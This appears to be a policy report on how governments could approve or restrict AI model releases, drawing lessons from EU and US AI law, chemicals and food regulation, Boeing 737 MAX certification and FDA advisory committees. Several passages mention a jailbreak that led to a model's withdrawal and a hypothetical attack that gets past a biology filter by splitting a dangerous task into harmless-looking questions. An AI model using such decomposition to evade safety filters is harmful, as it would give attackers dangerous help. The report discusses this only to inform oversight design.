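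The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, leaves the first decision to the developer. The code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter sets and explains its own criteria for acceptable risk, then judges each model against them. It promises to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise to add mitigations or hold the model back. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or shortly afterwards in some cases, but the office does not have to approve the report before release. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

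In the biology case, the developer would decide that its filter was good enough and release the model. If the AI Office had doubts, it could ask for the volunteer study and the results of the attack on the filter, then have its own experts split a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions. If those questions got past the filter, the Commission could request account monitoring or ask for the model's withdrawal, though either measure would be almost useless if the developer had published the weights. Developers could release harmless models without waiting for the government, but people would be using a dangerous one while the AI Office investigated.

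The EU does far better on procedure than the United States did in June. Its powers and the Code are public. A developer has a right to know the reasons for a decision, normally gets a chance to respond before it is made, and can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. But the published criteria are less helpful than they look because the Code leaves each developer to define acceptable risk. A developer could follow its own criteria and still not know when the Commission would consider a concern serious enough to intervene.

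The separation of testers from decision-makers is also incomplete. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which wants to promote European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. A Commission worried about a trade dispute might prefer not to receive an alarming evaluation of an American model. The Act partly offsets this with a panel of independent scientists who can formally warn the AI Office about a model. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is hard to say whether these protections work under pressure.

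### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places most of its duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers employed by developers.

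None of this lets an official order a mitigation. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can ask a court to fine it. But if the framework allows a weak filter, the company may keep it. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue, although losing customers might cost it more if a court ruled that it had broken its own safety promises.

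From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits. These address a weakness in California's approach, which relies heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. But an audit requirement does not by itself let the state order a mitigation. If an auditor found that the filter in the biology case failed when users split up their questions, the audit alone would not oblige the developer to fix it.

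### Improvised and statutory powers

The table leaves out Illinois, where the audits have yet to begin.

| | Published criteria | Stated reasons | Appeal | Testers separate from political decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, June 2026 | None for jailbreaks | No specifics in the letter | Courts, on an unsettled legal question | No; Cabinet members acted on a company's report |
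| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Classified tests; unpublished framework | No duty in the order to give them | No enforceable rights under the order | Weak; the NSA director sets the standard and applies it |
| EU AI Act | Public, but broad | Required | EU courts | Partial; the AI Office is inside the Commission, but outside experts can test |
| California's SB 53 | Public duties; developers set their own risk limits | The attorney general has to make a case in court | Courts | The state does not test models |

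Only one government in the table has withdrawn a leading model, and it had the worst procedure for doing so. The June episode is not strong evidence against approval regulation, because the officials were stretching an export law rather than applying a law on AI releases. The government intervened without such a law, even though the administration had promised not to burden developers with regulation.

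Several critics of the June order therefore want Congress to give the government a clearer power. Rasser proposes a new agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency remedies and protections against capture by industry. Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review, and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Anthropic, which had to withdraw both models from its customers, also thinks the government should be able to block an unsafe release if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

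## Should risk assessors also choose the response? Lessons from chemicals and food

In June 2026, members of the US Cabinet chose how to respond to the Fable jailbreak, apparently without an independent judgement of how dangerous it was. One remedy would be to have some people estimate the risk and others choose the response. Governments have tried several versions of this for chemicals and food and have argued about it for more than forty years.

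### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, American agencies' decisions about substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had become bitterly controversial. Some critics feared that officials' policy aims were distorting the science. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a science panel outside the agencies to assess the risks. Congress ordered a study of such proposals, and the National Research Council published it in 1983 as a report usually called the Red Book.

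The committee behind the Red Book divided the assessment of a chemical into four steps:

- **Hazard identification:** establishing whether the chemical causes a particular illness.
- **Dose-response assessment:** working out how the chance of illness changes with the dose.
- **Exposure assessment:** finding out how much of the chemical reaches people, with or without controls.
- **Risk characterisation:** describing the resulting risk and how uncertain it is.

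The committee recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between these steps and risk management, which comes afterwards. It did not ask for separate organisations, and it advised against moving assessment out of the agencies. It had compared four agencies that separated assessment staff from management staff to different degrees, and found no clear evidence that greater separation was better at keeping policy considerations out of the science.

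Separation also had drawbacks. Assessors need to know which controls officials are considering, or they cannot estimate how much exposure would remain under each. Officials need to talk to the assessors to learn how weak the evidence is. An outside body would probably also be slower to answer an agency's questions.

Instead, the committee wanted each agency to publish a written assessment before an important decision and to have independent scientists review it. The assessment would keep the scientific reasons separate from the policy reasons. The committee also wanted guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence. For example, experimenters usually give animals much higher doses than people receive, so someone has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the effect of a low dose. If the government chooses the model in advance, officials have less opportunity to pick one that makes a particular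 chemical look safe.

The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and accepted that they were partly policy judgements, even though they belonged in the assessment.

It also thought that reorganisation would not solve the main problem, a lack of data. At the time, scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 substances to cancer in people, while about 1,500 had reportedly caused cancer in animals. Moving the assessors to a new agency would not reveal which of those 1,500 were dangerous to people.

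### One agency makes both decisions

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, makes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responsible for both assessing risks and choosing the response. Before 2016, the agency had to weigh costs against dangers when it decided whether a risk was "unreasonable" (Environmental Defense Fund, 2015). A finding that a risk was reasonable could therefore mean that the chemical was fairly safe, or that it was dangerous but expensive to replace.

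Congress pulled the two questions apart in 2016. Under the amended law, in the U.S. Code, the agency works in this order:

1. It decides whether a chemical deserves a full evaluation, which takes nine months to a year.
2. It evaluates the risk, without considering costs, and decides whether the risk is unreasonable. It has three years, and can take six months more.
3. If the risk is unreasonable, it chooses controls, which can range from warning labels to a ban. At this point it considers costs, the chemical's benefits and, for a ban, whether substitutes will be available. It has two years from the end of the evaluation to issue a final rule.

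Costs can influence which controls the agency picks but, apart from limited exemptions, the controls must go far enough to remove the unreasonable risk. How strict they must be therefore depends on what "unreasonable" means. Congress never defined the word, and the agency has published a list of relevant factors instead of a definition, according to the National Law Review. Officials must still decide how likely and how severe an injury must be for the risk to count as unreasonable. They now make that value judgement during the assessment, where a reader could easily mistake it for a scientific result.

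Assumptions about behaviour can matter just as much. A 2024 rule stops the agency from assuming that workers wear protective equipment when it estimates their exposure. In 2025 the agency proposed to consider information about such equipment, but the National Law Review pointed out that it was unclear whether this would affect the exposure estimate, the verdict on the risk or the choice of controls. If the agency assumes when estimating exposure that every worker wears a respirator, it may conclude that a toxic solvent poses no unreasonable risk, and it would then have no basis under this part of the law for requiring respirators.

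The same proposal would let the agency leave some uses of a chemical out of an evaluation, according to the lawyers Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick. The proposal is the third version of these procedures since 2016. An administration can evidently change what future assessments will find by rewriting the rules for assessors, even if the experiments stay the same.

The process is also slow. By mid-2026, the agency still had to propose controls for fourteen chemicals, and a court had ordered it to finish ten evaluations by the end of the year, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. The agency can also delay controls it has already finished, so workers may wait longer for protection even when the risk has not changed. In July, it gave companies more time to install air monitoring and safety devices for two chemicals (Borst 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements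 for 2 chemicals*).

### Companies assess, committees advise

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. From ten tonnes a year, the company usually also has to assess the risks and describe how to control them. For most substances, then, the company assesses the risks and does much of the risk management, and officials examine only some of the files closely.

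Public bodies take a larger role when someone wants to restrict a substance across the EU. A member state, or the agency at the European Commission's request, prepares the proposal and makes the case for it. One expert committee gives an opinion on the risk and whether the restriction would reduce it, and another gives an opinion on the costs and benefits. The Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it.

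The restriction on microplastics shows how this can work. For the rubber granules that fill artificial sports pitches, one source of the pollution, the agency proposed either a ban after a transition period or a requirement for barriers and other measures to keep the granules on the pitch. The risk committee preferred the ban because it would prevent more pollution. The economic committee left the choice to policymakers because it depended on how much they valued the extra reduction. In 2023 the Commission adopted a ban on sales with eight years' notice. Each body answered a question it was equipped to answer, and the politicians could not claim that the experts had made the decision.

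### A separate assessor for food

EU food law goes furthest in separating the organisations that assess risks from those that choose the response. During the "mad cow disease" crisis of the 1990s, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe before scientists linked the disease to deaths in people. In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to give scientific advice independently of the officials who act on it.

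EFSA cannot approve or ban anything. The Commission proposes a decision and the member states usually vote on it. They must take EFSA's opinion into account, but they may also consider other legitimate factors, such as economic effects, public values and whether inspectors could enforce a rule.

| | US chemicals law (TSCA) | EU chemicals restrictions (REACH) | EU food law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the risk | EPA | Risk committee, building on the proposal and companies' data | EFSA, often after a first assessment by a member state |
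| Who weighs the costs | EPA, after it has judged the risk | Economic committee, then the Commission and member states | Commission and member states |
| Who chooses the response | EPA | Commission and member states | Commission and member states |
| When possible responses enter | Mostly after the risk evaluation | At the start, in the proposal | Applicants name the intended uses; officials add conditions later |

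### The glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, severely strained the European system. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

The two bodies reached different conclusions partly because they had different tasks. IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. It used publicly available studies, including some of commercial weedkillers with other ingredients. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies from the manufacturers.

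But EFSA disagreed with IARC about the hazard as well as the risk, even though they reviewed many of the same animal studies. IARC gave more weight to signs that tumours became more common as the dose rose. The European assessors gave more weight to direct comparisons with untreated animals, including animals from earlier experiments. Competent scientists could defend either approach, and the choice affected whether the same rat and mouse studies counted as evidence of cancer.

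The member states then had a long political fight over what to do. The Commission had at first sought to renew glyphosate's approval for fifteen years, but in 2017 the member states agreed to five. Five years was a compromise between governments that wanted to keep glyphosate and governments that wanted to phase it out, and no experiment could have shown that it was the right number.

When the approval came up again in 2023, EFSA found no "critical areas of concern", its term for problems that affect every proposed use and so stand in the way of approval. This headline finding was therefore close to an answer to the managers' question. A reader who saw only the headline could have missed that EFSA also found a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, and gaps in the data on people's diets.

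The member states voted twice, but neither vote produced a large enough majority for or against. The old approval was about to expire, so the Commission renewed it for ten years, with conditions that included a ban on spraying crops to dry them before harvest. Elected governments could have decided but left it to officials, which shows that separating assessors from politicians does not guarantee that the politicians will take responsibility.

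The separation did have some value, because governments that disliked EFSA's opinion could vote against renewal but could not rewrite it. It gave less protection against the companies' influence. Critics found that the German institute that prepared the first assessment had copied passages from the manufacturers' application. The institute replied that it had checked the passages and agreed with them.

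The EU responded with a 2019 law that requires companies to notify EFSA when they commission studies for an application, making it harder to hide an unfavorable result. EFSA also publishes the studies it receives, except for confidential details.

### How much evidence is enough

Some philosophers think no reform could completely separate assessment from values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

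An assessor who declares a model "dangerous" or "safe" has implicitly compared the damage from restricting a harmless model with the damage from releasing a dangerous one. Suppose the first mistake would do damage *F* and the second would do damage *M*. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it does less expected damage when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should restrict the model once danger is more likely than not. If releasing a dangerous model is 19 times worse, the developer should restrict it once the probability of danger exceeds 5%.

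Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability that a hypothesis is true and let someone else decide what to do. This is good advice, and it would remove some of the problem. But as Rudner had already argued, a scientist who reports a probability of 5% still has to decide that the evidence for that number is good enough.

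Heather Douglas found that scientists make such decisions during laboratory work. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses experiments in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who later examined slides of the same rats' livers counted different numbers of tumours. When a slide is ambiguous, a pathologist who leans towards calling it cancer will raise more false alarms, and one who leans the other way will miss more real tumours. The graders in the biology case would face the same problem when they couldn't tell whether a plan would work, and any probability they reported would already depend on hundreds of these small choices.

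Rudner and Douglas make it hard to believe that an assessment can be free of values, but it doesn't follow that assessors should also choose the response. Deciding how to read an unclear slide gives a scientist some influence over policy, but much less than deciding whether to ban the chemical. The Red Book's guidelines also offer a partial remedy, because they let officials who answer to the public settle many of the recurring choices openly and in advance. The National Academies' 1996 report *Understanding Risk* went further and argued that the people affected should take part in both the analysis and the decision.

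### Naming the options first

By the 2000s, American risk assessments had become very slow. The Environmental Protection Agency had been assessing trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent linked to cancer, since the 1980s. The National Academies' *Science and Decisions* (2009) observed that officials often have to decide before anyone can resolve the important uncertainties, so waiting for a complete answer has consequences of its own.

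The committee proposed that officials, assessors and affected people first list what the government could do about a chemical, usually including doing nothing, instead of starting with how dangerous the chemical is. The assessors would then estimate the risk under each option. Before the decision, they would check whether the assessment was good enough to tell the options apart. If it wasn't, they would go back and plan further work. Otherwise, officials would weigh costs and other considerations and choose an option.

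In the biology case, the options might be to release the model with the filter, add account monitoring, limit biology features to verified laboratories, or wait for a study of hands-on technique. The assessors would need to estimate how much more protection monitoring gives than the filter alone, and whether waiting for the study would be likely to change the choice, but they would not need to agree on whether the model was "dangerous". If monitoring looked better under every plausible estimate of the number of attackers, they could stop arguing about that number.

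This answers part of the philosophers' objection. An assessor who compares options doesn't have to give a single verdict that hides her view of which mistake is worse. She still has to interpret ambiguous results, though, and choosing which options to list also requires judgement. A developer that drew up the list alone might leave out the option to delay. The National Academies therefore wanted affected groups involved from the beginning, with time limits so that these groups could not stall the decision.

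Bringing officials in early also gives them more chances to pressure the assessors. For this reason, the committee kept the Red Book's distinction and insisted that officials' preferences must not influence the estimates. It recommended trial projects to test whether its safeguards would work.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI developers already mix assessment and management when they use capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that these thresholds can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. It recommends that several groups help set the thresholds, and that the thresholds include a margin of safety because the estimates are uncertain.

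The dispute over respirators has a close parallel in AI. If assessors assume that every user will go through the developer's filter, they may find little risk, and the developer may then conclude that it doesn't need a strong filter. Assessors can avoid this by estimating the risk both with and without the filter. They also need a rule for handling missing evidence. The National Academies found that chemicals without enough studies were often left out of assessments and so had no effect on decisions. An AI assessment could likewise leave out a dangerous ability that nobody has tested.

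Other parts of the chemicals model fit AI badly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) draws lessons from medicine, transport and food but warns that AI has no perfect analogue, and that many of its risks come from how people use a particular system, not from the abilities of the underlying model. Unlike a solvent, an AI model may also change while scientists study it. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, which makes exposure assessment especially difficult. AI assessors have no measure of how much a model helps an attacker that is as dependable as a dose-response curve.

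The Red Book's advice against separate organisations gives AI developers little support for keeping assessment in-house. Its committee was comparing arrangements within government, where the assessors' employer did not sell the chemical, whereas an AI developer sells the model it assesses. REACH does rely on manufacturers to assess their own substances, but they can use standard laboratory tests, and AI assessors mostly have no equivalent.

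The greatest difference is speed. A chemical could take six years to pass through all the stages of the American law, even without extensions. An AI company that released a model every two months would launch about 36 in that time. A regulator could still use the same method if it did the slow work before a model existed, by agreeing on the assumptions, the rules for missing evidence and a first list of possible responses. Assessors would then only have to run the tests and make the estimates in the weeks before release.

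## Can a manufacturer certify its own product? Lessons from aviation

European law lets chemical companies assess their own substances. American aviation law goes further and lets an aircraft maker's employees decide, on the government's behalf, whether parts of a new design meet the safety rules. Airliners approved this way have an excellent safety record. But the Boeing 737 MAX also went through this process, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

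### How the work is divided

American airlines cannot carry passengers in a new kind of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. For example, the manufacturer might submit an analysis of what would happen if a sensor broke. Someone with the FAA's authority then examines the analysis and accepts it or asks for more.

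The person who finds that an aircraft meets the FAA's rules often works for the manufacturer. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a unit inside the company make many of these findings. The company pays the unit's members, but they are supposed to represent the FAA while they do this work. A small FAA office oversees Boeing's unit and makes the findings that the agency has kept for itself.

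Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate some certification work because it gives them access to more experts, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned this review after the 737 MAX crashes from a panel that included NASA and nine foreign authorities. Air Freight News reported in 2025 that Boeing's certification programme had more than 1,000 workers, while the FAA's oversight office had 47 employees at the time of a 2021 audit, according to World of Aviation.

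The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, said the FAA's certification process had played a major part in an exemplary safety record. Over five years, there was about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. This record shows that flying can be very safe even when manufacturers do much of the certification. It doesn't prove that delegation makes aircraft safer, because pilots, mechanics and accident investigators also contributed.

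### The flight-control software

Boeing applied in 2012 to have the MAX approved as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. A manufacturer that changes an existing aircraft must show that the changed parts and anything they affect meet the rules, but need not reassess the rest. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It could tilt the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

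Safety engineers class each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and worse failures have to be rarer. Boeing assessed an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", one class below "catastrophic". No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). If Boeing had classed the malfunction as catastrophic, it could hardly have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

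The lower class still required a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing met this target partly by assuming that the aircraft would be in the relevant flying conditions only a thousandth of the time. Under that assumption, the equipment could meet the target with a failure probability of about one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this method non-standard.

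The assessment also depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would recognise a malfunction within one second and correct it within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in those four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which pilots could easily overcome.

The three seconds came from FAA instructions for test flights, which told test pilots to wait that long after recognising a fault before correcting it. Manufacturers used this waiting time to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond, even though test pilots, unlike airline pilots, knew what was coming. The panel found no studies supporting the figures. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic".

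### What the FAA did not know

Flight tests later showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speeds when it was close to a stall. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at those speeds. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed, so it had not analysed those failures for the version of MCAS it was about to sell.

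Hours after approving the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to the software from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that the software had changed. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not, according to a government audit quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Boeing had submitted no certification documents that described the change in detail. The international panel thought that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator,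 the part of the tail that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

The FAA originally planned to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. The discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training. A member of the delegated unit, who was supposed to represent the FAA, agreed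 with the plan.

At least four members of the unit knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had not been required to share the result. Other members had asked the right questions. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and after a test flight in 2016, one raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed the 2016 concerns, and the FAA never heard about them.

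The information did not reliably reach the top of Boeing either. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later said he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. This weakens the argument that a developer should decide because it knows the most, since the executive who signs the approval may not know about a danger that the company's staff understand.

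The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, said that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. AJOT reported that Republican leaders on the House committee reached a similar view and said the assumptions behind the decisions needed re-evaluation. The Democratic staff saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the system itself was flawed. These views are compatible, and they mean that stricter enforcement of the old rules might not have prevented the crashes.

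### The decision to keep flying

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times.

The FAA had the power to ground the MAX, but decided to keep it flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In November it ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to their flight manuals, after deleting a reference to MCAS from a draft of the order. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people.

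Spread over several decades, 15 crashes would be about one every few years, so officials may have thought that waiting a few months carried only a modest risk, especially since Boeing aimed to finish the new software by 12 April 2019. But the FAA said it did not ground the aircraft because it lacked the data to justify doing so. Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe to get it certified, yet even after 189 deaths the FAA was waiting for someone to show that it was unsafe. An AI law that puts the burden of proof on the developer before release should also specify who bears it when new evidence reopens the decision.

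A later audit, described by HSToday, found that the FAA's response followed its procedures, which left a lot to engineers' judgement. The agency also examined MCAS in detail for the first time. Its engineers concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the software from what Boeing had provided, but managers were still reviewing the engineers' report when the second aircraft crashed, according to The Columbian. A year after the 15-crash estimate, the FAA's head of aviation safety told congressional staff that he was not familiar with its details.

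On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor again triggered MCAS, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Passengers in those places were safer because their own authorities could overrule the FAA's judgement within their borders.

### The 2020 reforms and Boeing's powers today

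The MAX was grounded for 20 months. Before letting it fly again, the FAA addressed MCAS's dependence on one sensor, its repeated activation and its control over the stabiliser. The FAA (2022) listed these as separate safety issues.

In May 2020 the FAA published plans to change how it certified aircraft, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA also has to approve new members of a company's delegated unit, and the law forbids managers to interfere with the unit's work. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical design feature, it has to check the assumptions about how people will behave.

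Congress therefore kept delegation but tried to fix its specific failures. It is uncertain whether these fixes are enough. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices remained understaffed and that engineers at several manufacturers still faced undue pressure. By June 2026, two of the 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General were still open. One was to update the changed-aircraft rule, which had allowed Boeing to certify the MAX as a version of a 1967 design.

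Boeing has regained most of the power it lost. Its delegated unit continued after the crashes, although the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the usual five in both 2022 and 2025. But in 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, which confirm that each newly built aircraft is safe to operate. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing them on alternating weeks. Over the next eight months, inspectors found comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates, according to the FAA (2026). On 20 July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft again.

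The alternating weeks were a sensible trial, though Boeing knew it had to do well to regain its powers. The trial also covered only the routine part of certification. A well-built MAX with the original MCAS would still have been dangerous, because the flaw was in the design.

### Checks that an AI regulator could copy

An AI regulator that delegated some of its work could start by checking whether anyone repeats the safety analysis when the design changes. For each model, an inspector could list the changes since the last evaluation and ask who decided that each was too small to matter. The redesign of MCAS would have failed this check, and so would the developer in the biology case if it had connected its model to laboratory software without reopening the decision.

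The regulator would also need to know whether the developer's evaluators felt free to report bad results. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated staff who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A regulator could run such a survey itself every year. It could also compare the concerns in a company's internal records with those the company had reported to the regulator. At Boeing, the regulator would have found the ten-second test in at least six internal documents but in nothing sent to the FAA.

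Protecting staff from pressure would help little if nobody at the regulator understood their reports. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that too few FAA specialists may have worked on the MAX, and that some had limited knowledge of key technical aspects. An AI regulator could test its own staff by asking them to explain, without the developer's help, how a safeguard works and what would make it fail. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, while private auditors could do more of the work on company governance and security.

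Experts also need managers who listen to them. FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists about lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Even after both MAX crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests during the plane's recertification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An AI developer that helps run an official test could influence it in the same way, for instance by coaching the testers.

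### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is because a hazard depends on where people use the software. MCAS was dangerous because it controlled the tail of a particular aircraft. A general-purpose AI model can end up in thousands of products, many of which its developer has never seen, and trained operators will use only some of them. The developer cannot analyse all those hazards alone, and the companies that build the products may not know enough about the model.

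Aircraft makers and regulators also agree in advance how rare each class of failure must be. A delegated engineer at Boeing therefore applies a standard that someone else set, whereas an AI developer's evaluators would often have no standard to apply. Even in aviation, the figures were least reliable where they depended on human behaviour, such as the pilots' reaction times. Many AI risks also depend on human behaviour, including that of attackers who change their methods when one fails.

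Faster development makes delegation more tempting and more dangerous. The MAX took about five years to certify, and Boeing redesigned MCAS a year before certification ended, yet the FAA's key engineers didn't find out in time. With a new AI model every two months, a regulator might feel that only the developer's staff could keep up. But those staff would also have less time to notice that a small change had undermined an earlier test.

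Aviation also has a long record of accidents, and investigators' recommendations have shaped many of its rules. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that a system met its safety requirements. They blame the accidents on requirements that missed a hazard, citing MCAS as one example. AI developers have far fewer accidents from which to learn what their requirements have missed. They also don't understand in detail how their models work, which makes it hard to check whether a model meets any requirement.

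Delegation would be easiest to defend for routine AI tests. A developer and a regulator could take turns rerunning an established set of tests on minor updates, as Boeing and the FAA did with airworthiness certificates. If the results matched, the developer could do more of the tests. For a new ability with no established test, the regulator would need to do the first assessment itself or have someone independent of the developer do it.

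## How well does an approval authority decide? Lessons from medicine

A regulator that does its own assessments can still decide badly. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the FDA, the American drug regulator, because it has judged new drugs for decades and often asks outside experts for advice in public. Researchers can therefore compare the experts' advice with the FDA's decisions.

### How a drug gets approved

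Several groups examine the evidence on a drug before anyone can sell it. The company that wants approval, called the sponsor, runs the trials. It should first write an analysis plan stating what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Otherwise it could look at the data and pick whichever measure made the drug look best. FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then review the results. They don't have to agree, but a serious dispute they cannot settle can go to the FDA's commissioner, according to the US health department inspector general's report *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025).

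In difficult cases the FDA can consult an advisory committee, made up mostly of scientists from outside government. The committee usually votes on questions the FDA has written, but the FDA doesn't have to follow its advice. An FDA official then makes the decision, and staff must record the basis for it in the drug's file. After approval, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, can still restrict which patients it will pay for the drug to treat.

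A major advantage of this arrangement is that disagreements leave a record. If an official overrules a statistician or a committee, others can later read the objection and judge whether the official had a good answer. If a similar objection were raised at an AI developer, people outside the company might never see it.

### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which an FDA advisory committee voted. The FDA's final action went against the committee's advice 22% of the time. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 62 of these cases and more lenient in 21. In 48 of the 62, the FDA turned down a new product that the committee had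 favoured, though it later approved 29 of those products.

These figures, which make the FDA look more cautious than its advisers, cover only what it did within about a year of each vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, tracked the outcomes of votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021 over a longer period. By November 2022, the FDA had refused only five of the 147 new drugs with favourable votes, but had approved 20 of the 60 with unfavourable ones. In most of the disagreements over new drugs, then, the FDA was more lenient than the committee. When it approved a drug after an unfavourable vote, it typically did so almost two years later, when it may have had better evidence, but it rarely asked the committee to consider that evidence.

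Overall, the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes in the later study. Neither study checked whether the FDA or the committee had judged the product correctly, so this figure shows only how often they agreed. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA or predicted what it would do anyway, or that the FDA may have organised the committee to get the answer it wanted.

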